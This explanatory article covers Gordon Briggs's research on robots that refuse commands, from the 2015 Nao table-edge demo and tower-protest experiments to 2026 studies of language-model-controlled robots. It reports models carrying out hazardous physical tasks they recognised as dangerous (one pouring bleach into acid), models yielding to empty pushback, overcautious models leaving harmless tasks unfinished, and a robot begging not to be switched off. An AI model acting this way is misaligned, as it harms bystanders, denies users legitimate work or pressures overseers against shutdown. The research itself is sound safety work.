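# Gordon Briggs on robots that refuse unethical or inappropriate commands

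## Who Gordon Briggs is and why he wants robots to be able to refuse

Gordon Briggs is a computer and cognitive scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory who studies how a robot should respond when a person tells it to do something it should not do. With Matthias Scheutz, who directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University, he built robots that refuse orders and give a reason. Researchers use the word "directive" for any order, request or other utterance meant to get the listener to do something, and much of Briggs's work concerns the grounds on which a robot should reject one. The work reached the press through a short video. Vice's *Robots Are Learning How to Say No to Humans* describes how Briggs tells a robot in the video to walk over a ledge and the robot objects that this is unsafe. The robot was a Nao, a humanoid about 58 cm tall that weighs a little over 4 kg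 and detects obstacles with cameras and sonar. It ran on DIARC, the Tufts laboratory's control software, which links a robot's speech to its beliefs, goals and actions.

Briggs earned degrees at Cornell University in 2009 and 2010, then a joint doctorate in computer and cognitive science at Tufts, where he worked under Scheutz. By late 2016 he was a postdoctoral fellow at the Naval Research Laboratory, and he stayed there. *Much Ado About Nothing* (Khemlani, Bello and colleagues, 2021), a study he co-wrote on how people reason about events caused by something not happening, lists his affiliation as the laboratory's Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence, as does Briggs and Wasylyshyn's *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction* (2025). His publication list in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Gordon Briggs*, includes papers on how people perceive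 and describe the number of objects in front of them. It also shows that he continued to work on refusal, helping to run a 2023 competition on robot disobedience in an elderly care home and a 2024 workshop on rebellion and disobedience in human-robot interaction. Briggs and Wasylyshyn's *Beyond Justification* (2026), which appeared in March of that year, is about refusals that offer something constructive as well as a reason.

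### The case for disobedience

Briggs and Scheutz made their argument to general readers in *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, which Scientific American posted online on 25 October 2016 and printed in January 2017 as “The Case for Robot Disobedience”. They open with HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills most of a spaceship's crew and will not open the door to a survivor, but they are more concerned with the robots they expect soon, which will have rudimentary language and a limited understanding of their surroundings. The people giving the orders will be careless or confused, and sometimes dishonest. They argue that a robot that obeyed every command would act on these people's mistakes and deceptions, as well as its own misunderstandings.

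Suppose a household robot has to carry a bottle of olive oil from the kitchen to the dining table and dress the salad. Its distracted owner thinks it has reached the table and tells it to pour, but it is still in the kitchen. The robot pours the oil onto a hot stovetop and starts a fire. Nobody meant any harm, and the order would have been sensible if the robot had been at the table. The owner was wrong only about the robot's position, which the robot knew, so it could have prevented the fire by saying where it was instead of pouring.

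In another example, an elderly woman dozes off on a park bench beside her caretaker robot. A prankster walks by and orders the robot to buy him a pizza, and it goes, leaving her alone. The order is clear and buying a pizza is harmless, but the prankster has no authority to give the order, and the robot already has a duty to the woman. Better hazard sensors would not help, because the robot needs some record of whom it works for and what it owes them.

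In another example, a man is late for a meeting on an icy morning, and his voice-controlled car has slowed down because of black ice. He is busy with his notes, hasn't noticed the road and demands more speed. The car obeys, spins and hits an oncoming vehicle. As in the olive oil example, a person gives a bad order because he lacks a fact. When Steve Mirsky (2016) brought up driverless cars in the podcast *Getting Robots to Say No*, Briggs added that the passenger may not realise what the hazards are, or may be willing to take more risk than the car's designers would accept. In the second case, a warning about the ice changes nothing, and the car has to overrule a man who knows what he is asking for. The oncoming driver, who never agreed to the risk, is a good reason to overrule him. But saying that a car should overrule an informed passenger is a much bigger claim than saying that a robot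 should speak up when its owner has made a mistake.

Briggs and Scheutz write less about deliberate abuse, though their article's subtitle names "devious human masters" as a real threat. They imagine a disgruntled employee who knows what a factory robot can and cannot sense, tricks it into wreaking havoc and makes the damage look like a malfunction. The ability to refuse makes such abuse harder but doesn't prevent it, because people can still lie to a robot that checks its orders. Briggs and Scheutz concede that a malicious person could have tricked their own Nao robot into a damaging fall.

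### Refusing an order the robot could carry out

Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) made the academic case in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*. They observe that nobody minds when a robot turns down a job because it does not know how to do it or is physically unable to, but people become uneasy when the robot could do the job and declines. They therefore concentrate on two other grounds for refusal, that the robot has no obligation to do the job for this person and that doing it would break a norm. Both come from a longer list of "felicity conditions", a linguists' term for what must hold for an order to be appropriate.

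Three short exchanges show a robot wrongly saying "Okay" to a request. In one, a stranger in the street asks the robot to follow, and it does, as though anyone who speaks to it had authority over it. In another, a care home resident asks it to help in her room, and it goes, although its job at that hour is to stay available in the common area. The robot does have some general obligation to her, but not to provide this service at that time. This example is less clear-cut than it is made out to be. She may need help badly, and a bare "no" could be worse than leaving the common area unattended. A robot that refused her would at least have to get someone else to help.

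In the remaining exchange, a contractor laying a floor asks for one more plank, and the robot goes outside and rips a board off the neighbour's fence, which the contractor never intended. The robot had no notion of property, so it treated the order as permission to take any plank within reach. Briggs and colleagues write that if the contractor had asked for a plank from the fence next door, the robot could have assumed that consent had been given. That may be so, but the fence does not belong to the contractor, and a dishonest contractor would give the same order. Whether the robot should comply depends on how far it may take a speaker's authority for granted, as in the park bench example.

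For norms, they give the example of a person who orders a robot to walk or drive off a tall cliff. Objecting alerts the speaker if the order is a mistake, and refusing protects the robot's owner and the teammates who rely on it if the order is malicious. The robot does not need to work out the motive before it objects. This is probably the most practical point in the argument, because machines are poor judges of motive.

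The paper also includes a rewritten version of "Runaround", the 1942 story in which Isaac Asimov set out his Three Laws of Robotics. Under these laws, a robot may not harm a human being or let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. In the original, two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they urgently need to repair their base. The deposit lies among caustic vapours, and Speedy is an expensive model built to give extra weight to self-protection. Because Donovan gave the order casually, the robot's drive to obey only balances its drive to protect itself. It circles the deposit, reciting Gilbert and Sullivan, until one of the men goes for the selenium himself, which triggers the first law.

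Briggs and colleagues read the story as a failure of communication, though readers usually take it as a puzzle about ranking moral rules. Donovan didn't mention that lives depended on the errand, and Speedy could not tell him what was wrong. In their version, the robot radios back that it cannot retrieve the selenium because the vapours could damage it. Donovan asks whether it could finish the job anyway, and it says it probably could, with some damage. He explains that without the selenium the men may die, and the robot proceeds. In a second version, Speedy consults the geological charts before setting out and declines because there is volcanic activity in that sector. Donovan then names several other sectors where selenium can be found. Both times, the errand gets done because the robot first said no and explained why. People who work together do this constantly, and Briggs and colleagues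 call "no" the usual starting point for sorting out a misunderstanding.

### Soldiers and superintelligence

Powell and Donovan honestly forgot to mention something, so a refusal is easy to defend, but an officer who gives an illegal order may do so knowingly. On the podcast, Mirsky asked whether the armed forces offered a template, since they train people to follow orders but also expect them to use judgement about unlawful ones. Briggs answered with the work of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, whom he credited with much of the early research that brought robot ethics to public attention. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for military robots, named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It uses the robot's best knowledge of the situation to check a proposed action against a formal version of the laws of war and the rules of engagement, then decides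 whether the robot carries out the order. Briggs accepted Mirsky's suggestion that his own research amounted to fitting governors everywhere. The weak point of such a device is its input, because a governor that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will apply the rules for combatants to that civilian.

Mirsky also pressed Briggs on the article's claim that superintelligent machines that threaten humanity are the least of our worries "for the time being". Briggs replied that he had chosen those words to avoid taking a side on whether the fear was silly or reasonable. He regarded such machines as a long-term concern, if they were possible at all. He said that attention is limited and that plenty of near-term problems in robot ethics deserved it.

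Briggs made that remark in December 2016 and may well see things differently now. AI agents today often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Company rules now also address human control over superintelligence. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reported on a draft code of conduct that Microsoft wants to use in developing its models from 2027.

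### Who decides which orders are wrong

Briggs and colleagues say that a robot refusing a command on moral grounds puts the standards of an organisation, or of society at large, above what an individual may intend. The robot does not make these standards up. An earlier paper by Briggs and Scheutz, *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, defines a robot's "independent" moral reasoning as a separate check that runs in parallel with the human's own. The term does not imply that the robot arrived at its principles without human instruction or programming. The Scientific American article concludes that robots are sophisticated mechanical tools for which people must take responsibility.

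This answers fears of rebellion fairly well, but it leaves a different worry, because tools have makers and owners. When the car on the icy road refuses to speed up, humans are still in control, but the decision has passed from the man in the car to the company that set the limit. He has no obvious way to argue with that company at that moment. "Society at large" does not settle the matter, since someone has to choose which norms go into the machine. Briggs and colleagues themselves note that cultures hold different norms and weigh them differently, but they do not say who should choose.

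By contrast, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page September 2026 draft written for AI models, puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing the task, and requires the company's models to accept shutdown, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described the code as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Anyone who takes the code's ranking seriously will be wary of a machine that evaluates each order before obeying it. On this view, a mistaken refusal not only leaves the job undone but also teaches people that their instructions are negotiable.

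Microsoft and Briggs's team agree on one point, that a machine should stop and let its failure show. Microsoft wants a model to fail a task rather than work around its rules. Briggs and his colleagues warn against a robot that appears to accept an improper order but never carries it out, because this raises the problem of deception and leaves people with a false idea of how the robot works.

Briggs and Scheutz's position conflicts with Microsoft's, at least on paper, over the order to stop. The felicity conditions don't exempt that order, so a robot could in principle put "stop" through the same checks as "walk forward" and refuse it. Briggs told Mirsky that he was interested in cases where a robot should not act, and wrongly holding still is usually safer than wrongly acting, though HAL's refusal to open the door shows that this isn't always true. In practice, Briggs and Scheutz did not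 build a robot that refuses to stop. In their experiments with a Nao that protested against knocking down a tower, "Stop" was one of four commands on the participants' instruction sheet, and the robot obeyed it at any time. A rule that a robot may refuse to start an action but must always obey an order to stop would reconcile most of their case with Microsoft's.

Briggs's more recent work describes refusal as a kind of loyalty. Briggs and Wasylyshyn use the term "constructive disobedience" for a refusal that serves a higher rule or the speaker's deeper intent, typically because the speaker would not have given the order if they had known what the robot knows. They asked volunteers from two US Navy research centres, 55 of whom passed the attention checks, to read about two warehouse robots that are each ordered to put a pallet in front of an emergency exit. One complies, and the other refuses,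 citing safety regulations. On a seven-point scale of willingness to rely on the robot, the one that refused averaged 4.38 and the obedient one 2.86. The robot that refused also scored higher on every other overall measure of trust. Volunteers rated it slightly less predictable, however, which matters to anyone whose main concern is control. The refusal in the story was plainly correct, and Briggs and Wasylyshyn had not yet tested a robot that refuses when it should have obeyed. They suspect that such errors could make a robot lose more trust than it had gained from its good refusals.

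## The robot that would not walk off the table

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015), a five-page paper, describes the software behind the video of the Nao at the table's edge. Briggs and Scheutz presented it that November at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Most robots of the time could refuse an order only when they did not know how to carry it out or were unable to. Researchers in machine ethics had separately proposed ways for a robot to reason about right and wrong. Briggs and Scheutz wanted one system that could consider every kind of reason for refusing and then state the right one.

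Briggs and Scheutz start from the difference between understanding a request and agreeing to it. Herbert Clark, a psychologist of language, divided understanding into stages: the listener pays attention, hears the words, grasps their literal meaning and works out what the speaker intends. They add a further stage, taken from Julian Schlöder's 2014 master's thesis, in which the listener accepts or rejects the proposal. A robot can recognize that "Could you deliver the package?" is a request for a delivery and still have grounds to refuse.

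### Five conditions for accepting an order

Those grounds are the five felicity conditions. Knowledge is the simplest. A Nao with scripts only for sitting, standing and walking does not know how to make coffee. The examples for the other four come from *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026). Capacity means physical ability. A household robot cannot get someone a sandwich if its battery is flat. Goal priority and timing is about whether the robot can do the job now. A nurse robot should not fetch one patient a glass of water while another nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. Under social role and obligation, a cleaning robot may leave a spill alone because the schedule gives that floor to a different robot. Normative permissibility rules out an illegal U-turn by a robot taxi, even if the street is empty and the passenger points out that there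 are no police or cameras.

Briggs and Scheutz expected robots to handle these questions less well than people for the foreseeable future. Even the question of whether a robot knows how to do a task gets complicated once the robot can learn. It should then consider whether it could learn the task, who could teach it, and whether it would finish before the person lost patience.

Slavkovik and colleagues object that the scheme leaves out the robot's own schedule, which a new request may disrupt. The objection is a little unfair as a criticism of the list, which has a separate item for goal priority and timing. It is fair as a criticism of the software, because each goal in the program has a priority marker but none of the paper's seven rules determines that priority.

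### From an order to a reply

The procedure uses three parts of DIARC. The dialogue component processes language, the goal manager stores and runs scripts for actions, and the belief component holds the facts and rules the robot reasons from. Before the procedure starts, another part of the system, which also handles indirect requests, turns the sentence into a statement of what the speaker wants. The dialogue component then runs four checks.

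| Check | Where the software looks | Reply if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a directive for me? | The meaning of the utterance | No refusal, because there is no order to refuse |
| Do I know how to do it? | The goal manager's scripts and plans | "Sorry, I do not know how to do that" |
| Do my rules make it a goal? | The belief component | A reason taken from the robot's beliefs, such as "But, it is unsafe" |
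| Did the goal fail? | The goal manager's report on the action | The reason for the failure, or "Sorry, I cannot do that" if there is none |

If nothing goes wrong, the robot says "Okay".

The checks do not match the five conditions one to one. Knowledge has its own check, while obligation and permissibility share one. The robot seems to consider its capacity only when the goal manager starts an action and the action fails. This works for a walk that begins with a sonar reading, but it would work badly for pouring a liquid unless someone had put a similar test at the start of the pouring script.

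When the rules blocked a goal, a function looked up the facts responsible and picked a matching sentence for the robot's reply. Briggs and Scheutz say they wrote this function by hand and wanted a more general one. The robot could therefore explain only the kinds of refusal that its programmers had foreseen. Within those limits, its explanations were honest, because they stated the fact that had blocked the action.

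### Obligation and permission

The main rule decides whether an order becomes a goal. Write α for the robot and φ for the result that the speaker wants:

obl(α,φ) ∧ ¬per(α,¬φ) ⇒ goal(α,φ)

The robot adopts φ as a goal if it is obligated to bring φ about and not permitted to leave it undone. In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, these conditions are equivalent, so one would be redundant. Here, however, obligation depends on who gives the command, while permission depends on the action's possible effects.

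For obligation, the paper has two example rules, in which β is the speaker:

want(β,φ) ∧ isSuperiorOf(β,α) ∧ ¬isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ obl(α,β,φ)

want(β,φ) ∧ role(β,adminOf(α)) ∧ isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ obl(α,β,φ)

A supervisor can oblige the robot to do anything that is not on a reserved list, and only an administrator can oblige it to do the things on that list. One such obligation is enough to satisfy the main rule. A passer-by who is neither creates no obligation, so the robot need not obey the prankster who wants a pizza. The rules do not cover cases where two supervisors want incompatible things.

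For permission there is a single principle, in two steps:

∃α: hasEffect(φ, possibly(harmed(α))) ⇒ unsafe(φ)

unsafe(φ) ⇒ ∀α: per(α,¬φ)

The robot's safety rule counts an action as unsafe if it might harm any agent, human or robot, and lets every agent refuse an unsafe action. People often agree to things they are permitted to refuse, as a volunteer firefighter does, but this robot refuses whenever it is permitted to. It also doesn't distinguish a scratch from a death, or a remote chance of harm from a near certainty. Since the rule covers only harm, the robot could not object to ripping a plank off the neighbour's fence unless somebody had written another rule that counted the loss of a fence as harm.

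The robot treats an action as safe unless it can prove otherwise. In IEEE Spectrum's coverage, Ackerman, in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, spelled out the consequence: an action is fine as long as the robot does not know it is dangerous. A hazard for which nobody has written a rule therefore goes unnoticed. The paper prints one hazard rule, for edges:

ahead(noSupport) ∧ ¬∃exception(hasEffect(movedOneMeter(self), possibly(harmed(self)))) ⇒ hasEffect(movedOneMeter(self), possibly(harmed(self)))

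If there is nothing to stand on ahead, and the robot knows of no exception, then moving forward one metre may harm it.

### Why it refused twice and then walked

In the video, a person tells the Nao to sit down and then to stand up, and each time it says "Okay" and obeys. Then the person tells it to walk forward. The robot accepts the order as a goal because the speaker has the authority to give it and the robot has no belief yet that the move is dangerous. The goal manager starts the walking script, which switches on the sonar, and the sonar detects no surface ahead. The goal manager then marks the goal as failed and records that there is no support ahead and that this is why the move failed. The dialogue component looks up the reason, and the robot says, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead."

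The person repeats the order. This time the robot already believes that the support is missing, so the edge rule applies. Moving forward may harm the robot, so the move counts as unsafe and the robot is permitted not to make it. The order never becomes a goal, the walking script never runs, and the robot replies, "But, it is unsafe." In the software, the first reply reports a failed action and the second follows from a rule about harm, though a viewer would probably hear the same objection both times.

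Then the person says, "I will catch you," and the robot answers "Okay". The edge rule applies only if the robot knows of no exception, and the promise is one. The robot can no longer conclude that it may come to harm, so it is no longer permitted to refuse, but it still has its obligation to the speaker. When the person repeats the order, the robot says "Okay" and walks off the table into the person's arms. The person has to repeat the order, probably because the procedure includes a step that deletes the speaker's wish from the robot's beliefs.

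Briggs and Scheutz trace both refusals closely but not the acceptance. The walking script failed the first time because the sonar found no support. There is still no support after the promise, and they do not explain why the script doesn't fail again.

An exception also works only by persuading the robot that there is no harm to worry about. In Briggs and colleagues' rewritten "Runaround", the robot Speedy accepts damage to itself after hearing that two men may die without the selenium. The 2015 rules give a person no way to tell the robot that an errand is worth the damage.

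### "Our credulous robot"

The robot accepts the speaker's promise to catch it without checking whether the speaker is standing close enough or has ever dropped it before. Ackerman joked that he hoped the robot would never trust that person again after a failed catch, but the paper includes no rule that would let it learn from one. Briggs and Scheutz acknowledged the robot's limits in Scientific American, calling it "our credulous robot" and saying that it could not detect any danger except a hazard directly ahead. They added that their checks relied on the robot having explicit knowledge of many social and causal concepts.

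Making the robot ignore what people tell it would be the wrong way to fix this, as the video of the obstacle shows. A Nao refuses to walk into a wall in its path, but according to Ackerman the person giving the order knows that the wall isn't solid. People often know things that a sonar cannot detect, and a robot that explains its refusal lets them supply the missing fact. The robot still needs some way to tell a good correction from a bad one.

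Slavkovik and colleagues propose conditions for overriding a robot's refusal. A user could override a refusal that protects only the user, but not one that protects other people or the surroundings. If the danger is to the machine, an override would need an emergency, and they also ask who has the right to damage the machine. The person would also have to show authority and accept liability. By those standards the Nao complied too easily, since nobody needed it to leave the table. But "I will catch you" is not quite an override, because if it is true, the robot will not be damaged and the original objection no longer applies. In a case like this, checking the claim matters more than establishing who is liable. Even a quick check of where the person's hands were would have been an improvement.

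### The other refusal, and the press

In the remaining video, a person tells the Nao to disable its obstacle detection, and it replies, "You are not authorized to do that," Armbrecht reported in *What if robots learn to say no?* for the World Economic Forum. Briggs and Scheutz write that this demonstration used the supervisor and administrator rules, so switching off the detector was presumably reserved for administrators. That makes the handling of promises look odd, because the software restricts who may turn off a safety sensor, but the published rules don't restrict who may supply an exception to a safety rule.

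The press enjoyed the videos but did not always describe them fully. NPR's *Robots Are Being Taught How To Say 'No'* (2015), a short item on the radio programme *Morning Edition*, played the robot's objection and told listeners that the robot "didn't jump", although it walked off the table a few seconds later. Armbrecht mentioned this and called the robot open to persuasion. Ackerman observed that the robot had swapped Asimov's second and third laws, because it put its own safety ahead of obedience. That is true of the demonstrations, where the only hazards were to the robot, but the underlying principle is broader and covers harm to any agent.

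Three videos show that the software can produce these conversations, but not how often it would respond sensibly to an order its programmers had not prepared for. Briggs and Scheutz called the videos proofs of concept and left evaluation to future work. They planned to run the software on many combinations of orders and circumstances, such as a busy robot or one with broken arms, and pay online workers to rate its replies. They also planned to have people give it orders in person, using the can-tower task from their earlier experiments.

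### Robots that run on language models

Large language models now control some robots. They have information about far more hazards than anyone could write rules for, but they may not act on it. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven leading models five harmful tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. When asked in text for instructions, the models refused 73% of the time. When controlling a simulated robot, they refused between 18% and 25% of the time, depending on the type of control. Six of the models then ran a real two-armed robot, and with the main type of control they refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot. Each task had only one wording, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other instructions, but the drop is very large.

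Some of these failures occur because the model doesn't recognise an object or doesn't think about it. In 174 runs in which a model went ahead with the burner task, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability. But *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) found many cases in which the model did recognise the danger. Its eleven tasks pair an innocent instruction with a hazard in the scene, much like the olive oil and the hot stove. Across six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% when the models controlled a simulated arm. The three models with openly published weights accounted for the increase, with no measurable rise in the three closed models. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before it acted. One model poured bleach into hydrochloric acid after reasoning that this would release chlorine gas and deciding to mention it in its report afterwards.

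The 2015 robot could not note a danger and carry on, because once it infers that an action is unsafe, its main rule stops that action from becoming a goal. Briggs and colleagues argued in 2021 that a system which only learns from examples cannot justify its decisions, because it has no explicit principles to cite. Language models have weakened that argument, since they can produce fluent statements of the relevant principle. But they lack a dependable connection between stating the principle and acting on it, which an explicit rule provides.

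The credulity problem has persisted despite the change of technology. When a model in Alt's tests refused, a scripted operator pushed back as many as three times without adding any information about the hazard. In 74% of the episodes in which a model gave way, it did so after the first reply, which offered only reassurance. "I will catch you" was a better answer because it addressed the fall. Alt recommends requiring an override to acknowledge the specific hazard and setting rules about who may give one. The two GPT models never gave way in 1,131 episodes with pushback, but they were also overcautious, leaving 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished when controlling the arm.

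A checklist may help partly because it makes the robot consider every time whether to carry out a command. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a real robot arm in three household tasks, one of which was to put a knife in a toy basket. The model attempted the harmful action in all 15 trials. Grover then showed the same model the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15, and it agreed to all 15 harmless instructions used for comparison. During the trials, the control program had prompted the model only for its next movement and had given it no way to refuse on safety grounds. The sample is small, and Grover tested the question only on recorded images, not in a running robot, but the result supports the basic order of the 2015 procedure, in which the robot decides whether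 to adopt a goal before it starts to move.

A fixed list of hazards still has the weakness it had in 2015. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) say that checks against constraints engineers wrote in advance are "structurally blind" to everything else. Their system, SafeGate, has a language model list the possible hazards of a command, then matches each one to a safety template written by people. Fixed rules decide whether to authorise the command, reject it or defer to a person. If the model proposes a hazard that has no template, SafeGate defers. The Nao would have gone ahead, because it recognised only the dangers its rules covered. SafeGate still relies on the language model to identify the hazard.

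The 2015 procedure also had no way to ask a question before deciding. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) adds one and assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake: 1 for an unnecessary question, 4 for refusing a clear and harmless instruction, and 20 for carrying out an unsafe one. The program estimates how likely an instruction is to be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, then takes the action with the lowest expected penalty. It keeps the earlier condition of social role by treating an instruction from someone with no right to give it as unsafe. CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in its tests. The tests gave it a written description of each scene, so they did not show whether a robot could detect a hazard for itself, such as the edge of a table.

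## The robot that pleads for its tower

The person who ordered the Nao off the table meant it no harm and had useful information to add. Other people knowingly give harmful orders, and a flat refusal may only lead them to look for another way to do the harm. In *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress* (2012), Briggs and Scheutz also expected that operators of future robots might be able to override a refusal, so they tested whether a robot could talk someone out of an order by objecting and acting upset.

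### What the participants saw

The participants were Tufts students who believed they were testing a robot that understood spoken commands. Their instruction sheet described three towers of aluminium cans, one blue, one yellow and one red. The robot had to knock down at least one tower, and the more cans fell, the better.

The experimenter then left the room, supposedly to check a headset, and the Nao invited the student to watch it finish the red tower. It put the last can on top, raised its arms and said, "Yay! I did it!" It introduced itself and said that the tower had taken a long time and made it very proud. When the experimenter returned and carried the robot to the middle of the room, it waved goodbye and asked people to be careful around its tower.

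The robot knocked down the blue and yellow towers as soon as the student asked. When the student first told it to knock down the red one, the robot answered, "Look, I just built the red tower!" The second time, it said it had worked really hard on the tower. The third time, it said, "Please, no!", knelt, lowered its head into its hand and made sobbing noises. On the fourth order, it walked slowly to the tower with its head down, knocked it over and sobbed again. If a student gave up after the sobbing and later returned to the red tower, the robot refused at least once more.

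This was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which the experimenter listened from outside the room and controlled the robot. Unlike the robot at the table's edge, this one did not reason about whether to obey. Its replies depended only on how many times the student had asked it to knock down the red tower. Briggs and Scheutz write that an ethical robot would have to perceive a situation correctly, judge the order and then influence the person who gave it. The tower task tests only the last of these. They sketched an autonomous version that would track who owned each tower, including when ownership changed.

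### How many people relented

The 2012 paper covered two experiments. Briggs and Scheutz added another in their 2014 journal article, where the Nao objected on behalf of a second Nao that had built the tower. *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) compared a humanoid robot with a wheeled one. *When Robots Object* (Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, 2015) compared spoken protest with written protest.

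| Published | The robot's response to the order | Left the red tower standing |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | No protest | 0 of 10 |
| 2012 | Protest over its own tower | 4 of 10 |
| 2012 | Protest over its own tower, second experiment | 8 of 13 |
| 2014 | Protest over another robot's tower | 7 of 14 |
| 2014 | Humanoid protests over another robot's tower | 4 of 13 |
| 2014 | Wheeled robot protests over another robot's tower | 3 of 14 |
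| 2015 | Spoken protest over its own tower | 8 of 21 |
| 2015 | Written protest over its own tower | 11 of 21 |

In the groups that faced a protesting robot, 45 of 106 people (about 42%) spared the tower. These totals simply add up the results of small studies with different set-ups and are not a meta-analysis. In their 2021 review, Briggs and colleagues put the proportion at "roughly one-third to one-half", but it ranges from 21% to 62% in individual groups.

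Only the first experiment compared protest with no protest. Four of its 20 participants left the tower standing, and all four were in the protest group. If the protest made no difference, any four of the 20 were equally likely to be the ones who did so. There are 4,845 ways to choose four people from 20, and 210 ways to choose all four from the protest group of ten. The probability that all four would be in the protest group by chance is therefore 210/4845, or 0.043, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

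This one-sided test counts only results in the direction that Briggs and Scheutz had predicted. They justified it by saying that a protest, if it had any effect, should make people more hesitant. A two-sided test adds the opposite case, in which all four come from the group that heard no protest, and doubles the probability to about 0.087. The result also depends on very few people. If one of the four had toppled the tower, even the one-sided probability would have been 0.105.

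Ten people are also too few to show what happens without a protest. If a quarter of students would spare the tower anyway, a group of ten would still all topple it about 6% of the time. One participant in the second experiment did spare it without hearing a protest. According to a footnote in the 2012 paper, this person never ordered the robot to knock the tower down, but is still counted among the eight who spared it. Seven of the other 12 relented.

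A German experiment is much stronger evidence that a robot's plea can change what people do. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people spend about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with a Nao robot. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them that they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them not to and said it was scared. Thirteen of them left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no objection. The people who switched it off took 10 seconds on average if it had objected and less than five if it had not.

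The tower papers contain some errors. The 2012 paper gives the p-value for the first experiment as .4334, which would not be statistically significant, and the 2014 article corrects it to .0433. The 2014 article's results section reports that eight of 13 people in the second experiment spared the tower, which means five toppled it, but its discussion reports that six did. The Scientific American article reports that 12 of the 23 people who heard the protest spared the tower. That matches the results section, since four of ten spared it in the first experiment and eight of 13 in the second.

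### Another robot's tower, wheels and text

People were about as likely to relent when the Nao objected to the destruction of another robot's tower as when it defended its own. Briggs and Scheutz conclude that the display of distress matters more than who has been wronged. That may be true, but with 13 and 14 people in the two groups, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

The comparison of robot bodies has the same problem. The wheeled robot was an iRobot Create, which the researchers had built up to about the height of a Nao. Briggs and colleagues found no significant difference between the two and called this encouraging, because robots in hospitals or armies may not look human. But a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 24 percentage points in the wheeled robot's favour to 42 in the humanoid's. The humanoid condition was also an almost exact repeat of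 the 2014 journal experiment, with one Nao defending a tower that another Nao had built. The share of people who relented fell from 50% to 31% between those two runs, a larger gap than the nine points between the humanoid and the wheeled robot.

More recent work suggests that appearance does affect sympathy. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), participants watched videos of people mistreating a spider-like robot, a four-legged one and a humanoid, and felt more empathy the more human-like the robot was. Viewers of the spider-like robot felt they had to justify feeling bad for a machine, while one viewer of the humanoid imagined a small child being bullied. This need not contradict the tower result, since both tower robots talked, and someone can feel sorry for a robot and still insist that it obey.

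In the test of written protest, the Nao's words appeared on a laptop, with a beep to draw attention to the screen and a crying emoticon in place of the sobs. Slightly more people relented than when the robot spoke. Briggs and colleagues write that speech probably causes a little more hesitation, citing an additional statistical analysis, but this contradicts their own counts. They also call their main test one-sided, although the probability they report, .536, is two-sided. The counts are the better guide and give no sign that a voice helps. They don't rule it out, since a rough interval for the difference runs from 44 points in favour of text to 16 in favour of speech.

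The 2015 paper also suggests that people respond to the reason a robot gives. But in every tower experiment with a protest, the robot both gave a reason and displayed some distress, so the results don't show which of them influenced people. Briggs and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group in which the robot refused without giving a reason, and that the crying might have affected the results.

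### Why some people relented

Briggs and Scheutz distinguish four senses in which a robot's distress can be "believable". People may treat the robot as they would treat a person, whatever they believe about it. They may feel what they would feel if a living creature were crying. They may recognise that the robot is acting out crying. Or they may believe that it really is distressed.

Many participants treated the Nao like a person, at least briefly. In the first protest group, eight of ten sent it to a different tower after it objected, and the other two had saved the red tower for last. Although the instruction sheet listed only four commands, some people tried to bargain. One told the robot to knock the tower down and then rebuild it, and another offered to help rebuild it. A less sympathetic participant rebuilt the fallen yellow tower in front of the red one, hoping the robot would walk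 through both.

Participants in the protest group were also less comfortable giving the order, averaging 5.0 on a nine-point comfort scale, compared with 8.5 in the other group. But those who went through with it were not significantly more comfortable than those who relented. The 2012 paper describes its measure of comfort as crude. Briggs told Mirsky that people can recognise their reaction to a robot's emotional display as instinct and not act on it.

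The evidence is mixed on whether people relent because they credit the robot with agency, meaning a capacity to think and act for itself. In the second experiment, those who toppled the tower suspected more strongly that the robot was remotely controlled, as it was, scoring 7.6 out of nine against 4.4 for those who relented. Briggs and Scheutz first took this as a sign that people give in when they see a robot as having agency, but by 2014 they no longer thought the evidence was strong. People who heard a Nao defend another robot's tower considered it more autonomous than did people who heard one defend its own, but they were no more likely to relent. Answers to most other questions about agency, such as whether the robot seemed more like a person or a computer, did not distinguish those who relented from those who toppled the tower.

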